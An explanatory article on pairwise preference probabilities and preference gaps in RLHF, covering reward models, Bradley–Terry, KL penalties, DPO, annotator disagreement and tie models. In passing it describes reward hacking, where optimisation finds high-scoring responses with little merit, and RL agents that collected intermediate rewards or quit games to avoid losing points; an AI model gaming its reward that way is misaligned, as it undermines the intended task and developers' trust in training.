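# Pairwise preference probabilities and the preference gap between two responses

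## How comparisons between responses are used to train language models

A language model can give many responses to the same prompt, and developers shape its behaviour largely by having people or other models compare those responses two at a time. The preference probability $p(y \succ y' \mid x)$ is the probability that whoever compares responses $y$ and $y'$ to a prompt $x$ will prefer $y$. The preference gap is that probability minus the probability that they will prefer $y'$, and it ranges from −1 to 1.

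Pairwise preference probabilities and preference gaps are part of the theory behind reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards the actions that bring higher rewards. An engineer has to write the rule that computes the reward, and a small mistake in the rule can lead to very bad behaviour. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) mentions agents that collected intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal, and others that quit a game early to avoid losing points. The survey traces the idea of learning the objective from preferences between behaviours, instead of writing a reward by hand, to independent proposals in 2011 by Akrour and colleagues and by Cheng and colleagues. The name RLHF came about a decade later.

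Learning from comparisons suits language models well because nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that people are far better at recognising acceptable behaviour than at specifying it formally.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, divides the standard pipeline into three stages. Developers start with a model already trained on a very large body of writing to predict the next piece of text, and fine-tune it on good responses that people wrote. Next they collect comparisons between responses and fit a second model, the reward model, to them. Finally they use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

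### One comparison, from prompt to record

Liu and colleagues take their running example from PRISM, a 2024 dataset of people's feedback on the responses of several language models. The prompt is "Do you know who the South African president is?" One response, from Flan-T5-XXL, gives only the name Jacob Zuma. The other, from OpenAI's GPT-4, names Cyril Ramaphosa, then adds that political positions can change and that the user should check a recent source. The person giving feedback preferred GPT-4's response.

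The two responses here come from different models, but a developer can also get both from the same model. A language model generates text by sampling each successive piece at random according to the probabilities it has computed, so two runs on the same prompt usually diverge within a few words.

An annotator or a judge chooses between the two responses. An annotator is a person, often a paid one. A judge is a language model that receives the prompt, both responses and instructions for comparing them, and outputs a verdict. "Judge" is a role, so the same model could also write responses. According to *CAMEL* (2026), a paper on reward modelling, developers used human annotators first and have since added AI judges to get feedback at scale.

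Each comparison is then stored in the dataset as a triple of the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response. Papers write it as $(x, y_w, y_l)$, where $w$ and $l$ stand for "winner" and "loser", or as $(x, y^+, y^-)$. Some developers ask annotators to rank several responses, and Halpern and colleagues note that developers often convert such rankings into pairs. A ranking of four responses yields six triples.

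The triple of prompt, winner and loser omits why the winner was chosen and how much better it seemed. In the South African example, the reason may have been that Zuma had left office in 2018, that GPT-4's response was longer and more polite, or both. A dataset may store such details alongside the triple, but the standard training methods use only the triple.

### Why developers ask for comparisons

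Asking annotators which of two responses is better, instead of asking them to score each out of ten, removes differences in how they use the scale. Suppose a strict annotator gives two responses 5 and 6, and a generous one gives the same two responses 8 and 9. They agree about which is better, but a model trained to reproduce the raw scores would be given a 6 for the better response and an 8 for the worse one, and would partly learn how strict each annotator is. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same problem among experts, who can give inconsistent scores to similar outputs. It adds that fitting a model to specific scores may hurt its performance on new material, since the training data in RLHF are often very limited.

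Comparisons also take less effort than demonstrations. Liu and colleagues point out that a person can often choose between two responses much more easily than write an ideal one. They also note that qualities such as tone, politeness or creativity rarely have a single correct example to imitate.

A comparison records which response an annotator prefers, but not by how much. A pair that the annotator would score 9 and 2 produces the same kind of record as a pair they would score 6 and 5. Comparisons remove disagreement about the scale, but not about which response is better. If two annotators disagree about that, their records conflict, and the training procedure has to reconcile them. According to the textbook, scoring responses one at a time may still suit some situations.

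### From winners to scores

A reward model is trained on comparisons to take a prompt and one response and return a single number, $r(x, y)$. Developers usually build one by replacing a pretrained language model's final layer, which predicts the next piece of text, with a small component that outputs a number. The model represents the prompt and response internally as a list of numbers (4,096 of them in LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta), and in the simplest version the new component computes a weighted sum of this list. Training adjusts these weights, and normally the rest of the network too, so that preferred responses tend to score above rejected ones. Developers use reward models because they can score responses that no annotator has seen.

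Only the difference between two responses' scores, the reward gap $r(x, y) - r(x, y')$, is meaningful. Adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change any of the comparisons, so the comparisons can't determine the zero point of the scale, and a score of 3.2 is neither good nor bad by itself.

A reward gap can be any number at all, while a probability has to lie between 0 and 1. The sigmoid function converts the one kind of number into the other:

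$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ has the values $\sigma(0) = 0.5$ and $\sigma(2) \approx 0.88$. Its output is close to 1 for large positive inputs and close to 0 for large negative inputs, but never reaches either.

The log-odds function is the inverse of the sigmoid. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio, $\log(p/(1-p))$. A probability of 0.75 gives odds of 3 to 1 and log-odds of about 1.10, while a probability of 0.99 gives odds of 99 to 1 and log-odds of about 4.60. The log-odds grow without limit as the probability approaches 1.

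Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the log-odds of one response being preferred to another equal the first response's reward minus the second's. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible under that assumption.

### Changing the policy, within limits

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Here the policy is the language model and an action is a whole response, so $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model answers prompt $x$ with response $y$. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the response's successive pieces of text. The last stage of the pipeline changes $\pi$ so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

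Developers measure that change against the reference policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which is typically a copy of the model saved after fine-tuning on human-written responses. Its parameters stay fixed while training updates those of the policy.

Training penalises distance from the reference policy because the reward model is only an approximation, and it is least trustworthy on text unlike anything in the comparisons. Unrestrained optimisation tends to end up in just those places, at responses with high scores and little merit. Researchers call this reward hacking. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For each response that the policy generates, one takes the logarithm of how many times likelier that response is under the policy than under the reference. The KL divergence is the average of this logarithm over the policy's own responses. Training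 then maximises the average reward minus a multiple $\tau$ of the divergence, which for one prompt comes to

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, r(x, y) - \tau \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \,\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over responses that the policy generates. If only two responses are possible and the reference gives each a probability of one half, a policy that also splits them evenly has a divergence of zero, and a policy that splits them 90 to 10 has a divergence of about 0.37.

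The constant $\tau$ controls how much a reward gap changes the policy. The best policy for the objective above multiplies the reference policy's odds between two responses by $e$ raised to the reward gap divided by $\tau$. If the reference policy is again evenly split and the reward gap is 0.5, the probability of the better-scoring response rises from 50% to about 62% with $\tau = 1$, and to more than 99% with $\tau = 0.1$. Halpern and colleagues warn that when the penalty is weak, an error that looked minor in the reward model can move a large share of the policy's probability. The accuracy of the reward gap, and of the preference probability behind it, therefore affects how the trained model responds.

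Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the usual algorithm for this optimisation. It generates responses, obtains their scores, and updates the policy, limiting the size of each step. Liu and colleagues list the amount of computation it needs among its drawbacks, since the policy must keep generating new responses throughout training.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy on the stored triples without a separate reward model. To score a response, DPO takes the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference, and multiplies the logarithm of that ratio by a constant $\beta$, which serves the same purpose as $\tau$. Training raises the score of the preferred response relative to that of the rejected one. If the policy gives the preferred response twice the probability that the reference does,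 and the rejected response half, the logarithms are about 0.69 and −0.69. With $\beta = 0.1$, the scores differ by about 0.14, which the sigmoid converts to a preference probability of 0.53.

DPO therefore needs no separate reward model and saves a lot of computation, but it keeps the reference policy and the assumption that links scores to probabilities. Liu and colleagues consider it most attractive when the policy is flexible enough to capture the structure of people's preferences. They think an explicit reward model can work better when comparisons are scarce or the assumptions are doubtful.

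### One recorded winner, an unknown frequency

Both routes start from records that each contain one winner, but the correct reward gap depends on how often that response would win. Suppose 97 people in 100 would prefer the response that names the right president, while only 55 in 100 would prefer the first of two competent birthday poems. One annotator judges each pair and chooses the more popular response both times. The dataset gains two triples that differ only in their text. Under the Bradley–Terry assumption, however, the correct reward gap equals the log-odds of the preference, which are about 3.48 for the presidents and 0.20 for the poems, so the first gap should be about seventeen times the second. A different annotator would have had a 45% chance of choosing the other poem, which would have reversed the winner and loser in that record.

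More annotators per pair would help, but only if developers keep the counts. Halpern and colleagues report that the developers of many prominent systems deliberately reduce the annotators' choices to a majority vote and treat the rest of the information as noise. A vote of 97 to 3 is then recorded the same way as a vote of 55 to 45.

A single win fits best with a preference probability of 1, for the poems as much as for the presidents, so a reward model has to estimate how often a response would win from comparisons of other pairs. If correct answers nearly always beat incorrect ones across thousands of comparisons, the model can give the two presidents a wide reward gap. This works only as far as the pairs are alike. Halpern and colleagues stress that the data are sparse, since a small group of evaluators compares a small number of responses and the model must extend the result to unseen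 responses, unseen prompts and a wider population of users.

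## What the preference probability is a probability of

Researchers use the preference probability $p(y \succ y' \mid x)$ for three different quantities. A value of 0.6 can be the share of people who prefer $y$ to $y'$, or how often one person prefers $y$ when asked repeatedly. It can also be a judge's confidence that $y$ is correct, even though whether $y$ is correct doesn't vary between comparisons. A list of winners and losers isn't enough to tell which of these the probability describes.

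### People who differ, people who waver and judges who are unsure

In work on language models, the chance usually comes from the choice of person. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, define the preference probability as

$$p(y \succ y' \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{h}\big[\mathbb{1}\{h \text{ prefers } y \text{ to } y' \text{ given } x\}\big],$$

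where $h$ is a randomly chosen person and the indicator $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it is false. The average of these ones and zeros is the share of people who prefer $y$. Each person has a settled preference, so all the randomness lies in who gets asked. A label in the dataset is then a single draw, which favours $y$ with probability $p$. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, also describe $p$ as the probability that a randomly chosen human prefers $y$.

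A share must be of some population, and the formula doesn't specify which one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a college admissions chatbot whose customers mostly have high incomes. Suppose that a response mentioning the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, is preferred by 90% of low-income students and 10% of high-income students. The response's preference probability is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26 if the population is 80% high-income, and 0.5 if it is split equally between the two groups.

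Developers also choose their annotator pools. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) notes that when OpenAI's researchers trained InstructGPT, they applied a soft cut-off to annotators who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. The share of such a pool that prefers one response reflects the judgments of people who already judge responses much as the researchers do.

An older tradition in psychology uses the probability to describe how one person's choices vary by chance. L. L. Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) converts the proportion of times that one stimulus beats another into a distance on a scale. In its basic form, the law applies to a single observer who judges a series of pairs. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) similarly assume an annotator who attaches an implicit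 weight to every response and chooses between two responses with probabilities proportional to their weights. This annotator prefers a response of weight 3 to one of weight 2 with probability 0.6. Dumoulin and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on enough of this annotator's choices recovers the weights, but warn that the method could work poorly for a population whose viewpoints differ.

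Psychologists disagree about why one person would answer the same question differently on different occasions. Birnbaum, writing in *Psychological Review*, contrasts two accounts. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober proposed that a person has a mixture of preference orders and samples one at random for each choice. Birnbaum and Gutierrez proposed that a person has one true set of preferences within a block of trials and sometimes makes a random error. Suppose someone chooses A six times in ten. Under the first account, the 60% is a fact about her preferences. Under the second, she may prefer A throughout and err 40% of the time.

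She may also have no preference at all. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched the PRISM dataset for people who had scored an identical exchange more than once. One annotator gave the same reply to "Hello", a greeting and an offer of help, scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Survey researchers use the term "non-attitudes" for answers like these, which people give because someone asked, without having an opinion. These were scores for single responses, but a forced choice between two such greetings would presumably be just as arbitrary.

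A judge's probability may be its confidence that a response is correct, or its prediction of the share of people who would choose that response. A judge could be certain that A is correct and still expect 40% of people to choose B. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains judges to predict the probability that a randomly chosen human annotator prefers a response. The aim is for a judge to distinguish between contentious pairs (50 to 50), pairs with a clear but not unanimous favourite (80 to 20), and pairs where the answer is objectively certain. However, the training labels came from a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which judged each pair under randomly sampled personas. The judges therefore learned to predict how often Gemini would prefer a response across personas, which may or may not resemble how often people would.

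### Annotators with probabilities of their own

Real annotators both differ and waver. *Diverging Preferences* (2024), for example, found clear disagreement on about 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in another. A two-level model allows for both. Each annotator $h$ has a personal probability $p_h(y \succ y' \mid x)$ of choosing $y$, and the population value is the average:

$$p(y \succ y' \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_h\big[\,p_h(y \succ y' \mid x)\,\big].$$

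One can picture each label as two draws, one to pick the annotator and one to pick her answer. Azar and colleagues' definition is the special case in which every $p_h$ is 0 or 1. Munos and colleagues also use intermediate values. One of their examples has three types of people in equal numbers. One type always chooses $y_2$ over $y_1$, and the other two choose each response half the time, so the population value is (1 + ½ + ½)/3 = 2/3.

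Standard reward modelling goes to the other extreme and gives everyone the same $p_h$. Liu and colleagues point out that this can bias the estimated rewards and produce a policy that suits the intended population poorly. Some models add a single reliability parameter for each annotator. Liu and colleagues consider that restrictive too, since an annotator may be much more reliable on some kinds of prompt than on others.

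### Two populations with a preference probability of 0.6

Suppose that $p(A \succ B) = 0.6$ in two populations, one divided and one wavering. In the divided population, 60% of people always choose A and 40% always choose B. In the wavering population, each person chooses A 60% of the time.

If a thousand people from either population answer once each, about 600 will choose A. A million answers would give a more precise estimate of the 0.6 but wouldn't help tell the populations apart, since each answer has a 60% chance of being A in both. Comparing different people's answers doesn't help either. Two people chosen at random both choose A with probability 0.36 and both choose B with probability 0.16, so they agree 52% of the time in either population.

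Asking the same person twice can distinguish the two populations. In the divided population, she always repeats her answer, while in the wavering population her second answer is independent of her first, so the two agree only 52% of the time. A single reversal therefore rules out the divided population. If ten people all repeat their answers, the wavering population is a poor explanation, because it would produce that result only about once in 700 tries.

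Most populations will fall somewhere in between. In the two-level model, if a person's two answers are independent given her $p_h$, the chance that they agree is

$$\mathbb{E}_h\big[p_h^2 + (1-p_h)^2\big] = p^2 + (1-p)^2 + 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p_h).$$

The first two terms give the rate at which strangers agree. Any agreement beyond that comes from the variance of $p_h$, which measures how much people differ from one another. The variance is 0.24 in the divided population and zero in the wavering one.

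*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a test of this kind. Participants compared pairs of responses to queries from their own ChatGPT histories, where one response drew on stored information about them and the other did not. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. This figure is rough because it comes from only ten people. The three-day wait made it harder for them to repeat earlier answers from memory, but it also gave their preferences time to change, so the reason for the reversals is unclear. Birnbaum and Bahra's *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency* (2012) treats a reversal within one block of trials as random error, and allows a person's true preferences to differ between blocks.

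Even two answers from each person don't determine how preferences vary across people. Suppose $p = 0.6$ for a pair, and 68% of people give the same answer both times. This could happen if two-thirds of people choose A 80% of the time and the other third choose it 20% of the time. It could also happen if one-third always choose A and the other two-thirds choose it 40% of the time. Most people lean towards A in the first population and towards B in the second, so a preference probability above one half doesn't guarantee that most people lean towards A. A third answer from each person could separate the two cases, but only with a large sample, because the chance that a random person chooses A all three times is 34.4% in the first and 37.6% in the second.

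Developers can also ask each annotator about more than one pair. Halpern and colleagues describe results for models in which an annotator's choices on different pairs all follow from how she weighs the responses' features. In these models, one comparison per annotator isn't enough to distinguish an indifferent population from one evenly split between strong opposing preferences. Two are enough, under mild conditions, to recover the whole distribution of annotator types.

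### A definition from the data alone

It is also possible to define a preference probability without any theory of annotators. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the distribution of triples of prompt, winner and loser, whatever process generated them. For a given prompt, let $f_{y}$ be the frequency of the triple in which $y$ beats $y'$, and $f_{y'}$ the frequency of the one in which $y'$ beats $y$. What they call the conditional preference distribution is

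$$\omega = \frac{f_{y}}{f_{y} + f_{y'}}.$$

The denominator covers every comparison of the pair, and the numerator covers those that $y$ won. If A and B were compared 50 times and A won 30, the ratio for A is 0.6. Because the formula divides by the total for the pair, a pair that is compared often and one that is compared rarely can have the same value.

The definition works equally well for labels from people, judges or a mixture of the two, so it can be used even when nobody knows how a dataset was produced. But the ratio also reflects any peculiarities in the labelling. If one annotator supplied 40 of those 50 labels, the 0.6 mostly reflects her preferences. The ratio equals the population share only if the people who labelled this pair were a representative sample of the population.

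The frequencies in the formula are also those of the underlying distribution, and a dataset is only a sample from it. The estimate from a single label is always 1 or 0, and a few more labels may not improve it much. Azar and colleagues give the example of a true probability of 0.8 that is estimated as 1 because there are so few labels. With three labels, this happens 51% of the time.

For a pair that never appears, both frequencies are zero and the ratio, 0/0, is undefined. The population share is still defined, at least in principle, because some share of people would choose A if asked, even if nobody ever asks them. A reward model will also produce a number for such a pair. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and nobody has compared A with C. Under the Bradley–Terry model the odds multiply, so A has odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 against C, or a probability of about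 0.69. The observed comparisons are just as compatible with 0.9 or 0.2. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if the model can represent the probabilities in the data, the best possible fit recovers them, but this guarantee covers only pairs that occur in the data distribution.

### What 0.6 means for a fact, a poem and a refusal

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia. Response A says Canberra, response B says Sydney, and 60% of annotators choose A. The 60% matters here only as evidence of which answer is correct. Coyne thinks that reducing the votes to a single winner may be defensible for objective facts, based on Condorcet's jury theorem. If 101 annotators each have a 60% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. A developer could then reasonably train the model to say Canberra and treat the other 40% of labels as mistakes.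 This fails when people share a misconception. If only 40% of people knew the capital, adding more annotators would make a majority for Sydney more likely.

If the 0.6 comes from one annotator who picks Canberra six times in ten, she is close to guessing, and asking someone who knows the answer would be better than asking her again. If it is the confidence of a well-calibrated judge, about 60% of the answers the judge rates at 0.6 are right, which is a good reason to look the answer up. Once someone has looked it up, there is no reason to keep 0.6 as a training target if the aim is accuracy.

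When people compare two birthday poems, there is usually no correct answer to look up. *Comparisons vs. Preferences*, a note on psychological measurement, distinguishes judgements about objects from preferences that depend on the person's own ideal. For example, someone who says which of two cups of coffee is sweeter is describing the coffee, but someone who says which cup they prefer is also describing how sweet they like it. If 60% prefer the first poem, the other 40% have not made a mistake. Coyne argues that when the aim is to learn a population's preferences, developers should keep the percentages instead of recording only the winner.

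Whether to personalise depends on which kind of population produced the 60%. In a divided population, a model that gives everyone the first poem disappoints 40% of its users, while a model that learned each user's taste could give everyone the poem they prefer. In a wavering population, users have no stable taste to learn, and even a perfect profile of a user would predict her choice only 60% of the time.

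Ghafouri and colleagues accept that an annotator who chooses A in 75% of contexts may have a real but weak preference for A, and that training a model on it can be defensible. But they think a model shouldn't learn variation that depends on the wording or order of the options. If a judge assigns a probability of 0.6 to one poem over another, it is best read as a forecast of what readers would choose, unless poems have some objective merit that the judge could be unsure about.

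Preferences about refusals are harder to interpret because they depend on both facts and values. For example, a parent might ask how to get into a teenager's locked phone. Response A declines, response B explains how, and A's preference probability is 0.6. This could happen even if every annotator is consistent and all of them would apply the same instructions in the same way. Siththaranjan and colleagues discuss a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which some annotators compared responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. If 60% of the labels for this prompt came from people with the harmlessness instructions, and everyone followed their instructions, the refusal would be preferred 60% of the time. The missing instruction is an example of what they call "hidden context", meaning anything that affects the labels but that the reward model doesn't receive as input. Each person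 would give the same label again under the same instructions, so the annotators would seem to disagree until someone checked which instructions each person had received.

If the annotators had the same instructions and still disagreed, how a developer may use the 0.6 depends on the annotators' role. Coyne distinguishes three. Annotators may apply the developers' judgement to cases the developers have no time to consider, in which case the developers can overrule them freely. They may provide evidence of what the community thinks about such requests, in which case the 60–40 split is itself the finding. Or they may have some authority to decide, a little like a legislature. A majority might then settle the matter, but Coyne thinks this requires a representative pool and developers who have agreed to be bound by its decision, and that the choice of voting rule needs a separate moral argument.

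Inconsistent annotators can also shift the result in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues studied a dataset of harmfulness ratings for prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100. The less consistent half of the annotators gave ratings about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half, and removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. If something similar holds for refusals, a developer who discards unreliable annotators may also make the model stricter.

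A judge that gives the refusal a probability of 0.6 may be unsure about a fact, such as whether the phone belongs to the user's child. It would then make sense for the model to ask, though the answer wouldn't settle whether parents should read their teenagers' messages.

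## The preference gap: definition, ties and related quantities

The preference gap compares the probabilities of the two opposite verdicts on a pair of responses:

$$D(y, y') = p(y \succ y') - p(y' \succ y).$$

Both probabilities are for the same prompt, which the notation here omits, and the same population or judge. If 70% of readers prefer the first of two poems and 30% prefer the second, the first poem has a gap of 0.4 over the second.

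No verdict can favour both responses, so the two probabilities add up to at most 1, and their difference lies between −1 and 1. The gap reaches 1 only if every verdict favours $y$. Swapping the responses swaps the two terms and so reverses the sign: $D(y', y) = -D(y, y')$. A response's gap over itself, $D(y, y)$, is zero because the two terms are then the same. If ties are impossible, $p(y' \succ y)$ equals $1 - p(y \succ y')$ and the definition reduces to

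$$D(y, y') = 2p(y \succ y') - 1.$$

The sign rule assumes that presentation order doesn't matter. An annotator who tends to pick whichever response she reads first will favour A in one order and B in the other, so $p$ has to be an average over both orders.

The gap is also the average score when each verdict counts as +1 if $y$ wins and −1 if $y'$ wins. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015) uses this average. A dueling bandit is a learning problem in which an algorithm repeatedly picks two options, sees which one wins, and tries to find the best. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) scores a single annotator's verdict in the same way, with 0 for indifference. Averaging these scores over many annotators gives the preference gap, with ties included.

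Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, define a "preference function" as $2P - 1$, where $P$ is the probability that one behaviour beats another. This equals the preference gap when there are no ties, and they use it as the payoff in a game between two policies. Munos and colleagues work with $p$ itself and call it "antisymmetric", meaning that the two probabilities sum to one. If $p(y \succ y')$ is 0.7, the reverse is 0.3. The term can mislead because it normally describes a function whose sign flips when its inputs are swapped, as the gap's does. An even contest is 0.5 for Munos and colleagues and 0 for Swamy and colleagues, so formulas need converting between the two papers.

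### What to do with ties

If 50% of annotators prefer response A, 30% prefer B, and 20% see no difference, the preference gap is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. But many training methods need a single probability for each pair, and there are two common ways to get one.

Counting a tie as half a win for each side gives A a probability of 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, so the gap is again $2 \times 0.6 - 1 = 0.2$. If $t$ is the share of ties, then $p(y \succ y') + t/2 = (1 + D)/2$, so counting ties this way preserves the gap for any $t$. Dropping the ties gives A a probability of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and raises the gap to 0.25. In general, dropping ties divides the gap by the share of comparisons that had a winner.

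Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018), in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, point out that giving each response half a point for a tie is equivalent, on average, to tossing a coin for the winner. The coin toss adds noise, though. In the example above, a single verdict has a variance of 0.24 if coins settle the ties and 0.19 with half-credit, so half-credit gives the same precision from about a fifth fewer comparisons. Annotators who have to choose may also not choose at random. If three-quarters of the undecided lean slightly towards A, a forced choice produces 65% for A and a gap of 0.3, while a tie option hides that lean.

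The phrase "win rate" is ambiguous when there are ties. *Recursive Self-Improvement for Long-Horizon Role-Playing Dialogue* (2026) defines three versions for its human evaluation: the share of all comparisons won, the share won among comparisons with a winner, and the share of all comparisons won when each tie counts as half a win. For the annotators above, these are 50%, 62.5% and 60%. The first is the easiest to misread, since a system that wins only 40% of comparisons is still ahead if it loses 25% and ties the rest. *From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts* (2026), on AI search, avoids the problem by reporting the gap. Annotators mark the new system's answer as good, same or bad relative to the old one's, and "Net Gain" is the number of good marks minus the number of bad marks, divided by the total number of judgments.

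Medical statisticians have argued about ties for years, because most pairs of patients in a clinical trial may tie. A trial can compare each treated patient with each untreated one, and a pair ties if neither patient has died or been hospitalized. In *Predicting Win‐Loss Probabilities for Composite Time‐to‐Event Outcomes*, Mao (2026) contrasts a treatment that wins 20% of pairs and loses 10% with one that wins 0.2% and loses 0.1%. If ties are ignored, the two look identical, with two wins for every loss. The preference gap, which medical statisticians call the "net benefit", is 0.1 for the first and 0.001 for the second.

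*Fallacies of Using the Win Ratio in Cardiovascular Trials* discusses the TRILUMINATE trial, in which the treatment had 11,348 wins, 7,643 losses and 11,634 ties. The ratio of wins to losses is 1.48, but it falls to 1.28 if each side gets half the ties. The article calls the higher figure a marked overestimate. It might be fairer to say that 1.48 correctly describes the 62% of pairs that had a winner, and is a problem only if someone takes it to describe the whole trial.

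The gap doesn't show how many ties there were. A gap of 0.2 can come from a 60–40 split, or from 20% who prefer A and 80% who have no preference. Choosing A disappoints 40% of people in the first case and nobody in the second, so the share of ties is worth reporting next to the gap.

### What a tie is evidence of

A tie may mean that two particular responses are equally good, but it is doubtful that it means the models that wrote them are equally good. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang et al., 2025) studied three datasets from Chatbot Arena, a website where users send a query to two anonymous models and pick the better response or declare a draw. Between 30% and 40% of the contests were draws. Rating systems usually respond to a draw by moving the two models' ratings closer together. Skipping those updates made the ratings slightly better at predicting later results, by 0.5% to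 3% in relative terms depending on the rating system, even though the later results included draws. Skipping the same number of contests at random made no difference.

Draws depended more on the query than on how close the two models were in rating. They were 37% more likely for the queries GPT-4.1 rated easiest and 35% more likely for those it rated most objective. In the tenth of contests with the largest rating differences between models, draws were only 4% to 11% less likely.

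Easy prompts pull the average gap between two models towards zero. Suppose half the prompts are so easy that every comparison ends in a tie, and on the rest one model wins 70% of comparisons and loses 30%. Its gap is 0.4 on the harder half, but 0.2 averaged over all the prompts.

### The Rao–Kupper and Davidson models

The Bradley–Terry model does not allow ties, so statisticians extended it in two main ways. Both extensions keep a reward for each response and add one parameter for how readily people declare a tie. Below, $r$ and $r'$ are the rewards of $y$ and $y'$.

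Rao and Kupper's model of 1967 assumes that people can't perceive very small differences. A judge perceives the reward gap with some random error and declares a tie if the perceived difference is below a threshold, $\log \nu$, in either direction. This leads to

$$p(y \succ y') = \frac{e^{r}}{e^{r} + \nu e^{r'}} = \sigma(r - r' - \log \nu),$$

$$p(\text{tie}) = \frac{(\nu^2 - 1)\, e^{r} e^{r'}}{(e^{r} + \nu e^{r'})(e^{r'} + \nu e^{r})}.$$

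With $\nu = 1$ there are no ties and the Bradley–Terry model returns. Larger values make ties more common.

Davidson's model of 1970 starts from a requirement about the winners: the ratio of $y$'s wins to $y'$'s wins should depend only on the two rewards, as it does in the Bradley–Terry model. It then makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities:

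$$p(y \succ y') = \frac{e^{r}}{e^{r} + e^{r'} + \delta e^{(r + r')/2}}, \qquad p(\text{tie}) = \frac{\delta e^{(r + r')/2}}{e^{r} + e^{r'} + \delta e^{(r + r')/2}}.$$

Here $\delta = 0$ rules out ties, and two equally good responses tie with probability $\delta/(2 + \delta)$.

*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) sets $\nu = 3$ in the Rao–Kupper model and $\delta = 2$ in the Davidson model, so that equally good responses tie half the time in both. With a reward gap of 2, the Rao–Kupper model then predicts 71% wins, 25% ties and 4% losses, while the Davidson model predicts 53%, 39% and 7%. The ratio of wins to losses is about 7.4 under Davidson, the same as in the Bradley–Terry model, but about 16 under Rao–Kupper. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) describes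 Davidson's model as "gated", meaning that one factor determines whether there is a winner and a separate one determines who it is. In the Rao–Kupper model, the threshold affects both.

The same verdicts imply different reward gaps under different models. A split of 50% for A, 20% ties and 30% for B implies a reward gap of 0.42 under Rao–Kupper and 0.51 under Davidson. Both models fit these percentages perfectly because each has two adjustable parameters, so determining which model is right requires many pairs of responses with the same tie parameter, rather than one.

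Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, note that when every pair of items is compared equally often, the strengths fitted by Davidson's model rank the items exactly as a points table would, with two points for a win and one for a tie. Those points are the scores of +1, 0 and −1 with one added to each, so this ranking is also the ranking by average preference gap. It does not depend on $\delta$.

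### Ties in reward modelling

Most preference datasets force a choice. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, work out how this affects a reward model if people follow the Rao–Kupper model and choose at random when they see no difference. The random choices split the ties evenly, so the preference gap stays the same. But a Bradley–Terry reward model has no ties, so it fits the same preference gap with a smaller reward gap. With $\nu = 3$, a true reward gap of 0.5 shrinks to about 0.38, and one of 2 shrinks to about 1.61. The reduction can never exceed $\log\frac{1 + \nu^2}{2\nu}$, which is 0.51 for $\nu = 3$.

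Liu, Ge and Zhu call this a bias, and it is one if the Rao–Kupper rewards are the true ones. The shrinkage preserves the order of the responses but isn't uniform. In this example, small reward gaps shrink by a quarter and large ones by a smaller proportion, so a developer couldn't undo it just by weakening the penalty $\tau$ during training, as they could with a uniform shrinkage. The paper's experiments support modelling the ties, but language models supplied the tie labels because human preference data with ties were scarce.

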